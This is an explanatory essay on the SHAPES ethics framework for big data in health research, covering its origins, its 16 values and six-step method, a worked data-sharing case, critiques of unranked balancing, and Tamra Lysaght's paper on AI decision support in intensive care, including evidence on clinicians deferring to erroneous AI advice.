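# The SHAPES ethics framework for big data in health and research, and Tamra Lysaght's part in it

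## Why the framework was written, and by whom (2018–2019)

The Ethics Framework for Big Data in Health and Research (the Framework) is a guide for people who must decide whether and how to use, link or share large collections of health data. A working group of twelve scholars wrote it, and the *Asian Bioethics Review* published it on 1 October 2019. *An Ethics Framework for Big Data in Health and Research* (Xafis, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) lists 16 values at stake in such decisions, including privacy and public benefit, and sets out six steps for weighing those values when they conflict. Six companion papers in the same issue, called the domain papers, apply the method to particular areas of health data use.

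Tamra Lysaght, a bioethicist then at the National University of Singapore, was one of the Framework's twelve authors and also led the domain paper on AI in clinical decisions. Vicki Xafis was the Framework's first author. Lysaght is listed eighth, but that part of the list is alphabetical, so the position does not indicate how much Lysaght contributed.

Lysaght went to university as an adult, hoping to work in the biotech industry, but earned a doctorate in the history and philosophy of science. The thesis examined how people in policy disputes use science rhetorically to support moral arguments. In a *Member Spotlight* profile from the International Society for Stem Cell Research, Lysaght describes empirical bioethics as using social science methods and public deliberation to inform ethical questions. Much of Lysaght's work concerns stem cell treatments, including the businesses that sell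 unproven ones, but it also covers genomics, health data and AI in healthcare. In 2018, the year the working group formed, Lysaght began leading a publicly funded project on trust in health data sharing and joined the expert panel of a Singapore advisory council on AI and data ethics, according to a staff profile from the National University of Singapore (NUS). Lysaght is now an associate professor at Sydney Health Ethics, a bioethics centre at the University of Sydney, and keeps a visiting post in Singapore, according to NUS's *A/Prof Tamra Lysaght*.

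### Big data, and why removing names is not enough

Scholars' definitions of big data list between three and seven features. The working group chose not to add another definition and used the three features that all the lists share. Volume is the quantity of data, both the number of people a dataset covers and the amount of detail it holds about each of them. Variety is the mix of forms (tables, images, audio) and sources (laboratories, websites, device users). Velocity is the speed at which people can transmit and analyse the data.

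Epidemiologists have long handled very large datasets, sometimes in real time. Xafis and colleagues say that newer developments, chiefly huge online repositories and AI, have changed how people store, access and share the data. They also include smaller datasets in their concerns, because someone may later link them to others, and those who govern the data need to consider that possibility.

Health research had relied on two protections, removing people's names from the data and asking their permission first. The group started from the view that neither protects people well enough any more.

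Removing names is problematic partly because many countries' laws treat identifiable and anonymised data very differently. Lysaght, Chan and colleagues (2023) explain in *An ethical code for collecting, using and transferring sensitive health data* that Singapore's two main statutes, on personal data and on human biomedical research, cover only data that identifies people. According to *Religious Perspectives on Precision Medicine in Singapore*, an institution there can share de-identified data with research partners, including private companies, without approval from an ethics board. Data wrongly labelled "anonymised" therefore loses several safeguards.

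Singapore's data protection regulator, whose guidance Xafis and colleagues quote in a footnote, does not consider data anonymised if there is "a serious possibility" that someone could re-identify a person, given the other information an organisation has or is likely to get and the safeguards it has in place. Under that test, a file can stop being anonymous even if nobody changes it, because more information has become available to the organisation.

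The Framework lists three ways in which a masked file can still reveal information about a person. In identity disclosure, somebody matches a record to a named individual. In attribute disclosure, somebody learns a fact about a person by placing that person in a group, such as the patients in a cancer registry. In inferential disclosure, somebody uses the released data to infer a fact about a person with high probability.

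Suppose a cancer registry releases a file without names that gives each patient's sex, year of birth, neighbourhood and date of first treatment. A local gym keeps a list of members' names that records when people froze their membership. If the registry file holds one woman born in 1958, and the gym list holds one woman born that year who froze her membership the week the patient's treatment began, anyone with both files can be fairly sure whose record it is, which is identity disclosure. Now suppose that three records fit, and that only three women of that age live in the neighbourhood, all of them on the gym's list. Nobody can tell which record belongs to whom, but everyone in the registry has cancer, so the files still reveal that all three women have it. This is attribute disclosure. Inferential disclosure can affect a woman who has no record in the file. If a fuller version of the file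 shows that nearly every patient on a certain drug has an advanced form of the disease, anyone who sees from a pharmacy's records that she buys the drug can make a good guess at her condition.

Statisticians can reduce this risk to an acceptable level with privacy models, which specify conditions that a dataset must meet before release, given assumptions about what an attacker might know. Researchers designed these models for static datasets, however, and big data is not static. A suitable model would need, among other things, to keep anonymised records linkable enough to be useful, to specify how much protection remains when someone merges several protected datasets, and to run without enormous computing effort. The first two requirements are in tension because the links that make a merged dataset valuable to a researcher are the same kind that exposed the woman at the gym.

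Xafis and colleagues argue that big data raises the risk of re-identification, but they give no figure for how often it happens. Their argument may not need one. They point out that the only way to bring the risk to zero is to share nothing. If that is right, someone has to decide for every release how much risk is acceptable and for what benefit, and that decision can't be made by statistical methods.

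In another footnote, Xafis and colleagues record a point made by one of the outside experts the group consulted, that people can suffer from the use of their data even when nobody can identify them. The footnote refers only to policy decisions in general, but one example would be a government cutting a service because of an analysis. The cut would affect the people in the dataset and others like them, even if the data were perfectly anonymised.

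### What consent can no longer cover

Informed consent is a person's agreement to take on the risks of a study or a health programme. That agreement means little unless somebody can describe the risks, and with big data often nobody can. For example, a patient may agree to give blood for a diabetes study. Ten years later, a team in another country may want to combine the results with shopping records to study something else. Nobody could have described that use on the original consent form.

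The Framework argues that going back to people for fresh consent often fails in practice, because there are too many people to ask and funders allow too little money and time. Even where researchers can reach everyone, they may be unable to list all the uses that later users will find for the data. The Framework concludes that institutions relying heavily on consent need other acceptable ways to protect people, not that consent has stopped mattering.

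Participants in the discussions that led to the Framework saw the problem differently. Schaefer (2019), in *Ethics in the Era of Big Data*, describes three papers by participants in a symposium held in Singapore in March 2018. One, about Malaysia, sought to repair consent through "dynamic consent", in which people use online tools to follow what happens to their data and keep some control over it. Another, by a group of bioinformaticians, made nearly the opposite complaint, that current practice overemphasises privacy at the expense of the public interest and holds up research that would help patients. The third asked how to use disease surveillance data responsibly beyond its first purpose. Schaefer took from the symposium a shared view that the existing models of consent and anonymisation were inadequate. This shared view did not settle what should replace them, which probably explains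 why the group went on to write a method for deliberating rather than a set of rules.

### SHAPES and the working group

Science, Health and Policy-relevant Ethics in Singapore (SHAPES), a programme at the National University of Singapore's Centre for Biomedical Ethics, hosted the symposium. The National Medical Research Council, part of Singapore's Ministry of Health, funded SHAPES through a grant. According to the overview booklet, *An Ethics Framework for Big Data in Health and Research* (National University of Singapore, 2021), the grant was meant to build up bioethics expertise in the country and to support policymakers, government agencies and clinician-scientists.

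Schaefer writes that the symposium's discussions spurred the programme to convene an international working group. The dates suggest that the group was already planned. The events list in the National University of Singapore's *Science, Health and Policy-relevant Ethics in Singapore (SHAPES)* puts the symposium on 5 and 6 March 2018 and a three-day meeting of the working group starting on 7 March.

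E Shyong Tai and Graeme Laurie chaired the group. Tai worked in endocrinology at Singapore's National University Hospital and at the university's school of public health. Laurie held the chair of medical jurisprudence at the University of Edinburgh and had been the founding director of its institute for medicine, life sciences and the law, according to a profile in the *Asian Bioethics Review*, which he has also edited. Of the twelve members, seven worked in Singapore and five in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. Most were ethicists or lawyers. Shirley Sun, of Nanyang Technological University's school of social sciences, brought a sociologist's perspective and Tai brought a clinical one, but no member listed a post in computing or statistics.

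According to Laurie and Tai's (2019) editorial, *Delivering a Practical Framework for Ethical Decision-Making Involving Big Data in Health*, academics, governments and companies had written about big data for decades, but a hospital committee reviewing a request for patient records still had little practical guidance that dealt with the ethics across different kinds of health data use.

The group took its draft to a conference of experts, clinician-researchers and government officials in Singapore on 30 November and 1 December 2018. After the presentation and discussion of each domain, the organisers asked the audience to write down which issues the paper on that domain should cover and anything else they thought important. The authors worked these comments into the drafts. After another round of internal review, the group sent the papers to seven outside readers: Florencia Luna in Argentina,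 Mark Taylor in Melbourne, Kenneth Goodman in Miami, Patrick Tan and Sim Xueling in Singapore, and Nayha Sethi and Sarah Chan in Edinburgh.

The outside scrutiny came largely from people in the same field, some of them close colleagues. Sim worked at the same school of public health as Tai, and Sethi and Chan worked at Laurie's university. The journal, which received the main paper on 2 August 2019 and accepted it on 29 August, is the flagship publication of the Centre that ran the project. These ties don't make the comments worthless, and the footnote about harm without re-identification is evidence that at least one reviewer or other consulted expert changed the text.

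### How the group arrived at 16 values

At a full-day meeting in person, the members drew up a large set of candidate values. They then merged those that overlapped and set aside those with too little bearing on big data. They sorted the rest into substantive values, which the outcome of a decision should realise, and procedural values, which should guide how people reach it. They wanted each value to be broad enough to matter in several domains, but not so broad that it combined separate concerns. They wrote definitions that a non-specialist could follow, without trying to settle philosophical disputes about justice or privacy.

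The group left out respect for persons because it thought this underlay many of the other values. It also left out efficiency, economy and practicability because it did not regard them as ethical values, although Xafis and colleagues add that decision-makers should always consider them. Xafis and colleagues do not say which other candidates the group dropped or how it settled disagreements, so a reader cannot check whether another group would have chosen the same 16 values from the same long list.

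The values were chosen through reflection by experts, followed by consultation with more experts. Specialists in several countries looked for gaps in the list, which gives some reason to think that it is sensible and has no obvious ones. This process did not establish whether patients or the wider public in Singapore hold these values, or would rank them as a bioethicist might. Members of the group were asking the public about data sharing at about that time, but in a separate study that played no part in choosing the values. *Who is watching the watchdog?* (Lysaght, Ballantyne and colleagues, 2020) reports that study's focus groups, held with 62 people between May and July 2019. The group also did not test the method on working committees before publication to see whether it improved their decisions. In later research, Lysaght and colleagues called the list an "a priori starting point",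 which seems about right.

### Whom it is for, and what it leaves to them

The authors wrote the Framework for anyone accountable for big data in health and research. They had in mind researchers and data scientists, policymakers, committees that review research ethics or grant access to data, and data controllers, who are legally responsible for handling personal data safely. They hope patients, research participants and other lay readers will also find it useful.

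Xafis and colleagues promise these readers help with spotting the values in play, worked examples of weighing one value against another, and a way to make decisions more open and easier to defend. They say they offer neither a single set of issues that fits every big data activity nor a single solution to a given problem. Schaefer had said much the same while the group was still drafting, arguing that the purposes and settings of data use differ too much for one answer to suit them all. A data access committee therefore cannot use the Framework alone to decide whether to release a particular file, and its members still have to use their own judgement.

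## The 16 values and the six-step method

The Framework gives a committee 16 values to consider and a six-step method for working through a decision. Nine of the values are substantive and seven are procedural. Xafis and colleagues say the list is not exhaustive, so a committee may add a value that matters in its own setting.

| Type | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive | Harm minimisation | Lowering the chance of real or perceived harm to people, including harm to their finances or reputation |
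| Substantive | Integrity | Acting in line with one's own values and accepted professional and scientific standards |
| Substantive | Justice | Treating people and groups fairly, and sharing benefits and burdens fairly among them |
| Substantive | Liberty/autonomy | Freedom from coercion, and the capacity of a person or group to direct its own affairs |
| Substantive | Privacy | Control over access to information about people |
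| Substantive | Proportionality | Using means that are necessary and suited to the end |
| Substantive | Public benefit | The overall good that a project does for society |
| Substantive | Solidarity | Commitment to share costs and benefits with people one recognises as relevantly similar |
| Substantive | Stewardship | Taking care of data while making it more useful |
| Procedural | Accountability | Others can examine decisions, and decision-makers answer for the consequences |
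| Procedural | Consistency | Applying the same standards to cases that do not differ in a relevant way |
| Procedural | Engagement | Stakeholders help to shape the activity |
| Procedural | Reasonableness | Relying on reasons that people widely accept as relevant and fair |
| Procedural | Reflexivity | Examining the limits of one's knowledge and one's own interests, and responding to them |
| Procedural | Transparency | Openness to public scrutiny |
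| Procedural | Trustworthiness | Deserving trust, whether as a person, an institution, a dataset or a system |

Some of the 16 values are selected far more often than others. In the National University of Singapore's booklet, public benefit and transparency are among the selected values for each of the first five domain papers, while solidarity, proportionality, consistency and reasonableness are selected for none of them. Each paper uses a few values to illustrate the method, so a value missing from all five may still be useful.

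### What the less obvious values require

Public benefit includes wellbeing, social cohesion, human rights and the way gains are distributed. Xafis and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to measure all of these by one standard. A committee therefore has to weigh them against each other before it weighs public benefit against another value. Suppose a project that links hospital records would shorten waiting times across a city, but mostly in the richer districts. The committee would have to judge whether the public benefit is large or modest, because the definition doesn't settle this.

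The same unequal gain also counts under justice, which covers the fair distribution of benefits and burdens at every stage from collecting data to sharing it. A careless committee could therefore count the gain twice. Justice is a very broad category, and a Singapore panel that Lysaght and colleagues later convened renamed it after discussing how complex the concept is.

Solidarity can exist within a group as small as a patient community or as large as the world's population. People with a rare disease might accept some risk to their privacy so that researchers can pool their records, even if a treatment will come too late for them. It is less clear what a committee should do when it thinks people ought to feel solidarity but has no evidence that they do.

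Stewardship has two aims, which can conflict. A hospital can be a bad steward by leaking its records or by refusing every researcher who asks for them. The framework defines privacy as control over access to data, either by the people the data is about or by a custodian whose decisions aim to promote their interests. A hospital can therefore share records without asking patients and still respect their privacy. A patient who objects to not being asked would have to appeal to autonomy instead.

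Among the procedural values, accountability and transparency are easy to confuse. A data access committee that publishes its minutes is transparent if they show outsiders what it decided and how, but it is accountable only if someone can also hold it responsible for the consequences.

Engagement requires that stakeholders' views influence the activity in some way, so informing people is not enough. If a hospital holds public meetings about a planned database, hears objections and then builds exactly what it had planned, it has not engaged anyone in this sense. The definition rules out consultation as a formality, but read strictly, it also has the odd result of excluding meetings where people simply like the plan.

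Reflexivity applies to both evidence and interests. A university that runs a health database and earns fees from companies that use it would need to notice the conflict of interest and manage the resulting bias. A reflexive institution also changes its policies in response to what it learns.

### Three considerations behind every decision

Xafis and colleagues consider three further concerns relevant to all decisions about big data: respect for persons, social licence, and vulnerability and power. Thinking about these helps a committee notice which of the 16 values are at stake.

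Respect for persons is a moral attitude that people and institutions show through what they do and fail to do. It underlies many of the 16 values, so it is not listed as one of them. A committee shows respect, for example, when it protects patients' privacy or asks for their views. Bioethicists have traditionally tied respect to individual autonomy, but the group wanted a broader idea that would also suit cultures in which people put less emphasis on deciding alone. Because researchers who use big data may never meet the people it describes, the group stressed communication and said that institutions should explain how they govern the data and what the risks are, and listen to people's responses.

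Social licence means that the public accepts an activity as legitimate, beyond its being legal. Institutions can look for evidence of it in research, citizens' juries, focus groups and media reactions. Xafis and colleagues warn against assuming it exists, even when people have signed consent forms. It also depends on local culture and on who the partners are, so people who accept a university's use of their records may object to a company's use of them. As an example of good practice, Xafis and colleagues cite the Scottish Health Informatics Programme, a national programme for electronic patient records that engaged the public from the start and won strong support.

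The Framework defines vulnerability as a greater susceptibility to systemic disadvantage, or a reduced chance to flourish, because of a person's physical, psychological or social circumstances. It adopts the view of the bioethicist Florencia Luna, one of its outside readers, that situations make people vulnerable, so the same person may be vulnerable in one setting and not in another. Attempts to protect people can also leave them worse off. Researchers long kept pregnant women out of drug trials, often for admirable reasons, and doctors now know too little about how many drugs affect them. Data on women who took those drugs while pregnant may be the only way to find out, so in this case concern for vulnerable people favours using the data.

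The big data divide separates those who control large databases, or can buy access to them, from those whose data they merely contain. Xafis and colleagues think unequal access may be unjust if it arose only because one side was vulnerable, or if it lets somebody exploit that vulnerability, but they do not regard it as unjust in itself.

Group harms affect people as members of a group, or the group as a whole. If researchers link a gene to an illness, carriers may pay more for insurance or face stigma even if they never fall ill. A group can also be harmed when none of its members are. The paper's example is an Amazonian tribe that shrinks as its members move into urban life, where every one of them flourishes. Governments sometimes intervene on a group's behalf, as Mexico did with a law that makes genetic data government property and requires approval for its export. Such a law may protect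 minorities from wealthy biotech companies, but it may also take away a minority's right to decide for itself.

Co-governance would give all stakeholders the greatest possible say in how institutions gather, store and share data. Xafis and colleagues count companies as stakeholders because they put up capital. They acknowledge that only a very small group can consult every member, and that members may disagree. Appointing representatives raises the questions of who can speak for a community and what happens when its interests conflict with those of some of its members. Co-governance also does not show how to protect privacy while opening a dataset to researchers. They conclude that co-governance may remain an ideal, and that transparency and accountability are worth having where it cannot be achieved.

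### The six steps

The method itself is short:

1. State the ethical problem.
2. Identify the substantive and procedural values that bear on it.
3. List the possible courses of action, taking account of policies and laws.
4. Weigh the options in the light of the values and the context.
5. Choose the option with the strongest ethical support, and reflect on how one's own position and interests influenced the choice.
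6. Communicate the decision openly to all stakeholders.

The group adapted these steps from existing procedures in healthcare ethics. The models that Xafis and colleagues cite in a footnote include a textbook co-written by group member Cameron Stewart. The group expects users to move back and forth among the first three steps, because a possible solution can reveal a value that nobody had noticed.

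Step 4 is the hardest, as the authors admit. They call the weighing deliberative balancing, which means deciding, with stated reasons, which of several conflicting values weighs more in a particular case. Decision-makers have to argue for putting one value ahead of another, not just count the values on each side, and they have to limit the harm that their choice may cause.

### A worked case: 2,000 hospital inpatients

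*Openness in Big Data and Data Repositories* (Xafis and Labude, 2019), one of the domain papers, demonstrates the steps most fully. In its example, a clinician-researcher called Dr A has finished a two-year study of how many adult inpatients carry drug-resistant bacteria and what puts them at risk. The study took swabs from the nose, groin and rectum of 2,000 people and recorded their antibiotic use, travel, housing and occupation. All signed a form allowing Dr A's team to share de-identified data "for research and teaching purposes". The ethics board that approved the study took this to mean conferences, journal papers, workshops and teaching. Now the journal where Dr A hopes to publish requires authors to put their underlying data in an online repository, and the study's funder strongly encourages it.

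At step 1, Xafis and Labude identify a conflict between the journal's demand and what the participants probably understood. The participants agreed to the sharing of anonymous data, but nobody can guarantee anonymity for records this detailed. They may not have realised that a repository could keep their data indefinitely and offer it to strangers for unrelated studies. But sharing would let other scientists check the results and get more use out of existing data.

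At step 2, Xafis and Labude select autonomy, privacy, public benefit and justice as the substantive values, and trustworthiness, transparency and accountability as the procedural ones. Several of these values can support conflicting conclusions. Dr A is accountable to other scientists, who want to check the findings, and to the participants, who received assurances. Justice supports giving Dr A proper credit and sparing patients repeat swabs, but it also counts against producing public benefits at the expense of participants who would object.

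They then set out and weigh five options:

- **Open access** would bring the greatest public benefit, but anyone could try to re-identify the patients. Xafis and Labude add that it could wrong participants who never found out, because it would fail to show them due respect.
- **Sharing on request** would leave the data hard to find, with no guarantee of its preservation, and Dr A would have to check every applicant.
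- **A restricted-access repository** would screen applicants and keep the data available for later studies, although nobody would have explained the arrangement to the participants.
- **Aggregate data only**, meaning totals and averages without individual records, would match what the participants expected and protect them best. It would also hamper attempts to reproduce the results, and the journal would probably refuse it.
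- **Contacting the participants again** would respect their wishes, but there may be no money for it and some people may have moved. Any refusals would leave an incomplete dataset, which the journal would very likely reject.

At step 5 they choose the restricted-access repository, without contacting the participants again. Dr A should look for one that is soundly governed and lets researchers set the level of access. The repository should check applicants' affiliations and qualifications and have them promise not to pass the data on or try to re-identify anyone.

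This is a defensible compromise, but the authors skip parts of their own method. Step 5 also calls for reflection on the decision-maker's interests, and they include none, although Dr A has an obvious interest in publishing in that journal. The journal's likely refusal counts against the two options closest to what the participants had agreed to. At step 6, Dr A informs the funder and the ethics board, which had understood the consent form more narrowly but does not get to rule on the choice. Dr A may also name the repository on a university website so that other researchers can find the data. Nobody tells the participants, although they are surely stakeholders.

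The selection of values at step 2 probably mattered too. Xafis and Labude leave out engagement, a value that would have strengthened the case for asking at least some participants what they thought. They also leave out harm minimisation, although they rely on reducing harm when they defend their choice.

### Equal weights and the problem of disagreement

Another committee could follow the same six steps, accept the same facts and the same seven values, and deposit only aggregate data because it gave more weight to what the participants had been led to expect. The Framework contains no rule that would show either committee to be wrong. All the values start with equal weight, and Xafis and colleagues write that the Framework "cannot and does not include guidance on how to prioritise them".

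Xafis and colleagues note that the three background considerations may guide a decision even though the values start out equal. These considerations do not break the tie here, because both committees can appeal to them. One can cite respect for the participants, and the other can cite future patients who are vulnerable to resistant infections.

In *Why ethical frameworks fail to deliver in a pandemic*, Degeling, Williams and colleagues (2023) make a similar complaint about public health ethics. They had worked on government-funded projects to develop ethical frameworks, and the pandemic led them to doubt the value of such tools. They write that frameworks that list values for consideration can justify a range of conclusions, and that without more specific guidance people tend to favour culturally familiar values such as autonomy. Their example is a British framework for adult social care,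 which implicitly emphasised autonomy when the public could not yet make informed decisions about the risks of COVID-19. A data access committee usually has more time than a health ministry in an emergency, so some of their criticisms apply less to it. But the tendency to favour familiar values does not depend on haste, so a committee may begin with an unstated ranking of values even when its members believe they have none.

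Xafis and colleagues reply that people who disagree about substance may still agree about procedure. In their example, a health service cannot meet every need, and people may dispute which needs come first but still accept a fair set of rules for deciding how to spend the money. They also point out that utilitarian, libertarian and human rights theories can produce definite answers, but each is contentious. Their method relies on values that different theories share, so people with different moral outlooks are more likely to accept it.

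That last point is weaker than it looks. A libertarian and a utilitarian may both agree that liberty and public benefit belong on the list but still disagree about most cases in which those values conflict, because they weigh them differently.

The stronger part of the reply concerns reasons. *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* (DeMarco and Ford, 2006) distinguishes intuitive balancing, in which people rank one value above another without giving reasons, from deliberative balancing, in which they give them. Suppose parents refuse a blood transfusion for their child on religious grounds. One approach, which philosophers call specification, is to rewrite the general rule until the conflict disappears, for instance by saying that doctors must respect parents' refusals unless these amount to neglect. DeMarco and Ford object that the new rule hides the considerations that produced it. Someone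 using deliberative balancing would say that the child will die without the treatment, that the treatment carries little risk, and that the parents' wishes therefore count for less here. Stating these reasons also shows what would change the answer, such as a smaller benefit or a more burdensome treatment.

The philosopher Henry Richardson, who developed specification, had argued that balancing tends to mask people's real reasons and gives them an excuse to be lazy. He accepted balancing only within a single principle, as when a surgeon compares the harms and benefits of an operation. DeMarco and Ford answer that even this surgeon has to compare death, disability and changes in behaviour, which cannot be measured on one scale either. If balancing such different things is acceptable within a principle, it is hard to see why it becomes unacceptable between principles. They claim that balancing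 lets people who disagree see what a decision is based on, though it does not always produce the right decision.

Grill and Dawson (2015), in *Ethical Frameworks in Public Health Decision-Making*, explain why giving some values fixed priority over others would not be an improvement. Suppose officials may restrict liberty only when this is necessary to stop an epidemic. Quarantining 100,000 people would have a 0.8 probability of keeping further infections below 1,000, and quarantining 500,000 would raise that probability to 0.9. Officials cannot tell from the rule which quarantine is "necessary" until somebody balances the extra safety against the liberty of another 400,000 people. A rule that always put privacy first would have a similar problem, because it would either forbid nearly all data sharing or need a threshold of acceptable risk, which someone would have to set by weighing privacy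 against the benefits of sharing.

So the lack of a ranking is a weak objection by itself, since the obvious alternatives either still require weighing or give absurd results. The inpatient case also gives some support to the claim about open reasons. Because Xafis and Labude wrote out their options and reasons, a reader can see how much the journal's demands mattered and that nobody planned to tell the participants, which would not have been clear if they had only announced that Dr A had chosen a secure repository.

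But reasons do little good unless the people affected can learn of them and object, which the 2,000 inpatients could not do. Agreeing on a procedure also requires agreeing on who takes part, which the six steps leave open. Xafis and colleagues claim too much when they write that "robustly justified conclusions" result from such procedures, because a committee can record every step and still weigh the values badly.

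Grill and Dawson ask more of decision-makers in their own five-step method. Officials rank the options, explain the ranking by comparing values, and submit the explanation to an oversight body, which may be the public. They might explain, for example, that A is better than B because A's drawbacks matter less than B's. Over time the decisions come to resemble case law. An official who detains 100 people for two weeks to save one life should, other things being equal, do the same to save two, and an official whose moral outlook changes should say so. McDougall and colleagues (2019), in *The practice of balancing in clinical ethics case consultation*, suggest more modest aids for hospital ethicists, including comparing considerations in pairs and deliberating as a group.

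A data access committee could adopt these practices without changing the Framework's values or steps. If it approved a restricted repository for Dr A, it would record why the public benefit outweighed the participants' expectations in that case. If it refused a similar request the following year, it would have to explain why. Consistency is already one of the 16 values, but none of the six steps includes reviewing the committee's earlier decisions.

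## The six applications of 2019, and Lysaght's intensive care case

*AI-Assisted Decision-making in Healthcare* (2019) applies the Framework to clinical decision support systems, software that analyses patient data and gives clinicians predictions or recommendations. Lysaght wrote this domain paper with the legal scholar Hannah Yeefen Lim, Xafis, and Kee Yuan Ngiam, a surgeon at Singapore's National University Hospital. Hospitals have used decision support for decades. The older systems mostly followed rules that people had written, while the newer ones learn from large datasets that outsiders may never see.

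### Four problems and five values

Some machine learning systems reach their results in ways that even software engineers cannot follow. A doctor who disagrees with such a system has to decide whether to override it without knowing what it took into account. Lysaght and colleagues therefore want developers to make recommendations explainable. They also compare the software to an X-ray machine, which doctors can use without understanding its engineering as long as they know how well it performs and where it fails. These demands differ, because published error rates would satisfy the X-ray standard without explaining why the software had flagged a particular patient.

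The software also raises the question of who is liable for mistakes. If a doctor overrides it and the patient is harmed, a court may ask whether the doctor missed something the software had picked up. A doctor who worries about being sued for overriding the software therefore has a reason to follow it. Courts had not yet tested this kind of liability in 2019. Singapore's Court of Appeal had ruled in 2017 that doctors must meet a different standard of care when they advise patients than when they diagnose or treat them, so liability might depend on the stage at which a doctor used the software.

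The second problem is harm to groups. If software predicted which people with diabetes would stick to their treatment plans, an insurer could offer cover for complications to those with good prospects and charge the rest more, or refuse them. People with little money or poor access to care already tend to have worse outcomes, so this would disadvantage them further. Privacy law may not prevent it, because an insurer can build these risk profiles from aggregated data that names nobody.

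Health systems also have a legitimate interest in efficiency. A hospital can use software that searches all its records to find out quickly that a generic drug is as cost-effective as a branded one, and spend the savings elsewhere. But this requires information to flow freely out of patients' records, which gives patients less control over it.

Finally, doctors who use these systems also supply the data for them. The software works better when doctors enter information in a structured way, as a researcher would, but filling in extra fields leaves them less time for patients. Lysaght and colleagues suggest building the software into normal care so that nobody has to enter the same data twice.

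They choose five values for these problems. Professional integrity means that a qualified person makes the final decision and that hospitals train staff not to rely too heavily on the software. Justice requires developers to disclose biases in their training data and build in ways to detect new ones. Public benefit requires good evidence of benefits, and greater risks require greater benefits. Transparency means that clinicians should not rely on a recommendation whose logic they do not understand. Accountability makes developers responsible for making the software explainable and doctors responsible for what they do with its advice.

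### Predicting who will survive intensive care

In the paper's case study, a developer offers to build an app for the intensive care unit of a large university hospital. The app would predict in real time which patients have a significant chance of leaving hospital alive and recovering their ability to function. It would also help managers plan the use of beds and staff.

Patients could benefit, because intensive care is invasive and for some only prolongs dying. Doctors know that their estimates of survival are subjective, and a matching prediction from the app could make them more confident in telling a family that further treatment will not help. Lysaght and colleagues cite evidence that families' unrealistic expectations contribute to useless treatment. Hospitals already have electronic scoring systems for prognosis, such as APACHE, but the app would save clinicians time by taking its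 data directly from the patient's record.

The most serious danger is a self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose the app gives 100 patients almost no chance of survival, although ten of them would recover with full treatment. If doctors stop treating all 100, they all die, and the predictions look perfect in the hospital's records. An app that keeps learning from those records may then give similar patients even lower chances. Lysaght and colleagues want the app to record how clinicians reached their decisions, so that it is not retrained on biased data. Such a record would help to identify deaths that followed the withdrawal of treatment, but it would not show which of those patients would have lived.

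Skewed data could make this worse for some groups. If poorer patients in the training data died sooner because of their circumstances, the app may predict shorter survival for poorer patients in general. Doctors who acted on the prediction would treat them less, and the resulting deaths would seem to confirm it.

Lysaght and colleagues also care about why the hospital wants the app. They accept savings as a secondary benefit if the main purpose is to spare patients burdensome treatment that cannot help them. If the main purpose were to save money, families could reasonably fear that someone was judging what the patient was worth. This distinction makes sense but is hard to apply, because the developer promotes the app on both grounds and a hospital can always claim the better motive. A better test would be whether the hospital provides longer, more expensive care when the app identifies patients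 who would benefit from it.

They conclude that using the app would benefit the public if patient care comes first, doctors remain accountable and staff tell patients or families about it. The clinical team must also be able to understand any prediction that conflicts with its own. Before introducing the app, the hospital should have research on its accuracy, and someone should study how doctors use it when they talk to families.

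### What the case leaves out

The paper condenses the Framework's six steps into four headings: stating the problem, getting the facts, identifying the values, and considering the options and deciding. Fact-finding is a useful addition, but the case has no separate step for communicating the decision, and the head of the unit never has to reflect on her own interest in saving the unit's resources.

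The list of options is also incomplete. It includes only introducing the app or not, although the call for prior research points to a third option. The hospital could run the app for a year without showing its predictions to the doctors, then compare the predictions with what happened. The predictions could not influence treatment during that year, so the hospital would learn how accurate the app was before anyone relied on it.

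Autonomy and harm minimisation are not among the five values, but Lysaght and colleagues discuss both. They say that patients' and families' wishes should continue to count, and that developers and hospitals should minimise harm. They treat patients' wishes mainly as part of professional integrity, which in their account also requires doctors to refuse families' demands for invasive treatment that will not benefit the patient.

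Whether a treatment benefits someone depends partly on what that person wants. One patient might accept weeks on a ventilator for a 5% chance of going home severely disabled, and another would refuse. Someone also has to decide how much recovery counts as "functional" in the app. If autonomy were on the list, the unit would have to ask patients or their families what they would accept before treating a poor prediction as a reason to stop treatment.

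Under public benefit, a large enough gain for the health system can justify a risk to a few patients. A separate duty to minimise harm would push the hospital to add safeguards even when the benefits outweighed the risks, such as a second doctor's opinion before anyone withdraws treatment. The hospital might well still introduce the app with such safeguards in place.

### Doctors' reliance on AI

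In 2019 Lysaght and colleagues wrote that there was "currently no evidence" that doctors would defer to the app over their own judgement. They thought this especially unlikely at the end of life, where decisions involve moral questions that software cannot settle. They still recommended training because of the concern.

Evidence from other areas of medicine now makes that confidence hard to sustain. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

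The researchers had invented the product, and a hospital would probably not buy one that was wrong three times in ten, so these figures do not show how often doctors make mistakes in practice. But other studies have had similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review from September 2026, cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy below baseline. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which physicians tended to follow a large language model, an AI system that produces text, even when it was wrong.

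Doctors can also benefit too little from good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites an earlier trial in which access to the language model GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), AI suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased suggestions sharply reduced the gain. So whether software helps a doctor seems to depend on the doctor and on how often the software errs.

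None of these studies concerns intensive care. The moral weight of the decision may make doctors there more careful, as Lysaght and colleagues expected. But according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more when an AI's output is harder to check. A radiologist can look at the mammogram again, but nobody can check a prediction of death before deciding whether to continue treatment. Stopping treatment also makes the prediction come true. I therefore expect the risk to be at least as great in intensive care.

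The same review reports that explaining an AI's output does not consistently reduce over-reliance and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) describes the effect of different explanation formats on doctors' decisions as unclear. Explanations would still help a hospital or court work out afterwards what went wrong. In the 2019 paper, they are also meant to help doctors decide when to override the software, but the evidence for that is weak.

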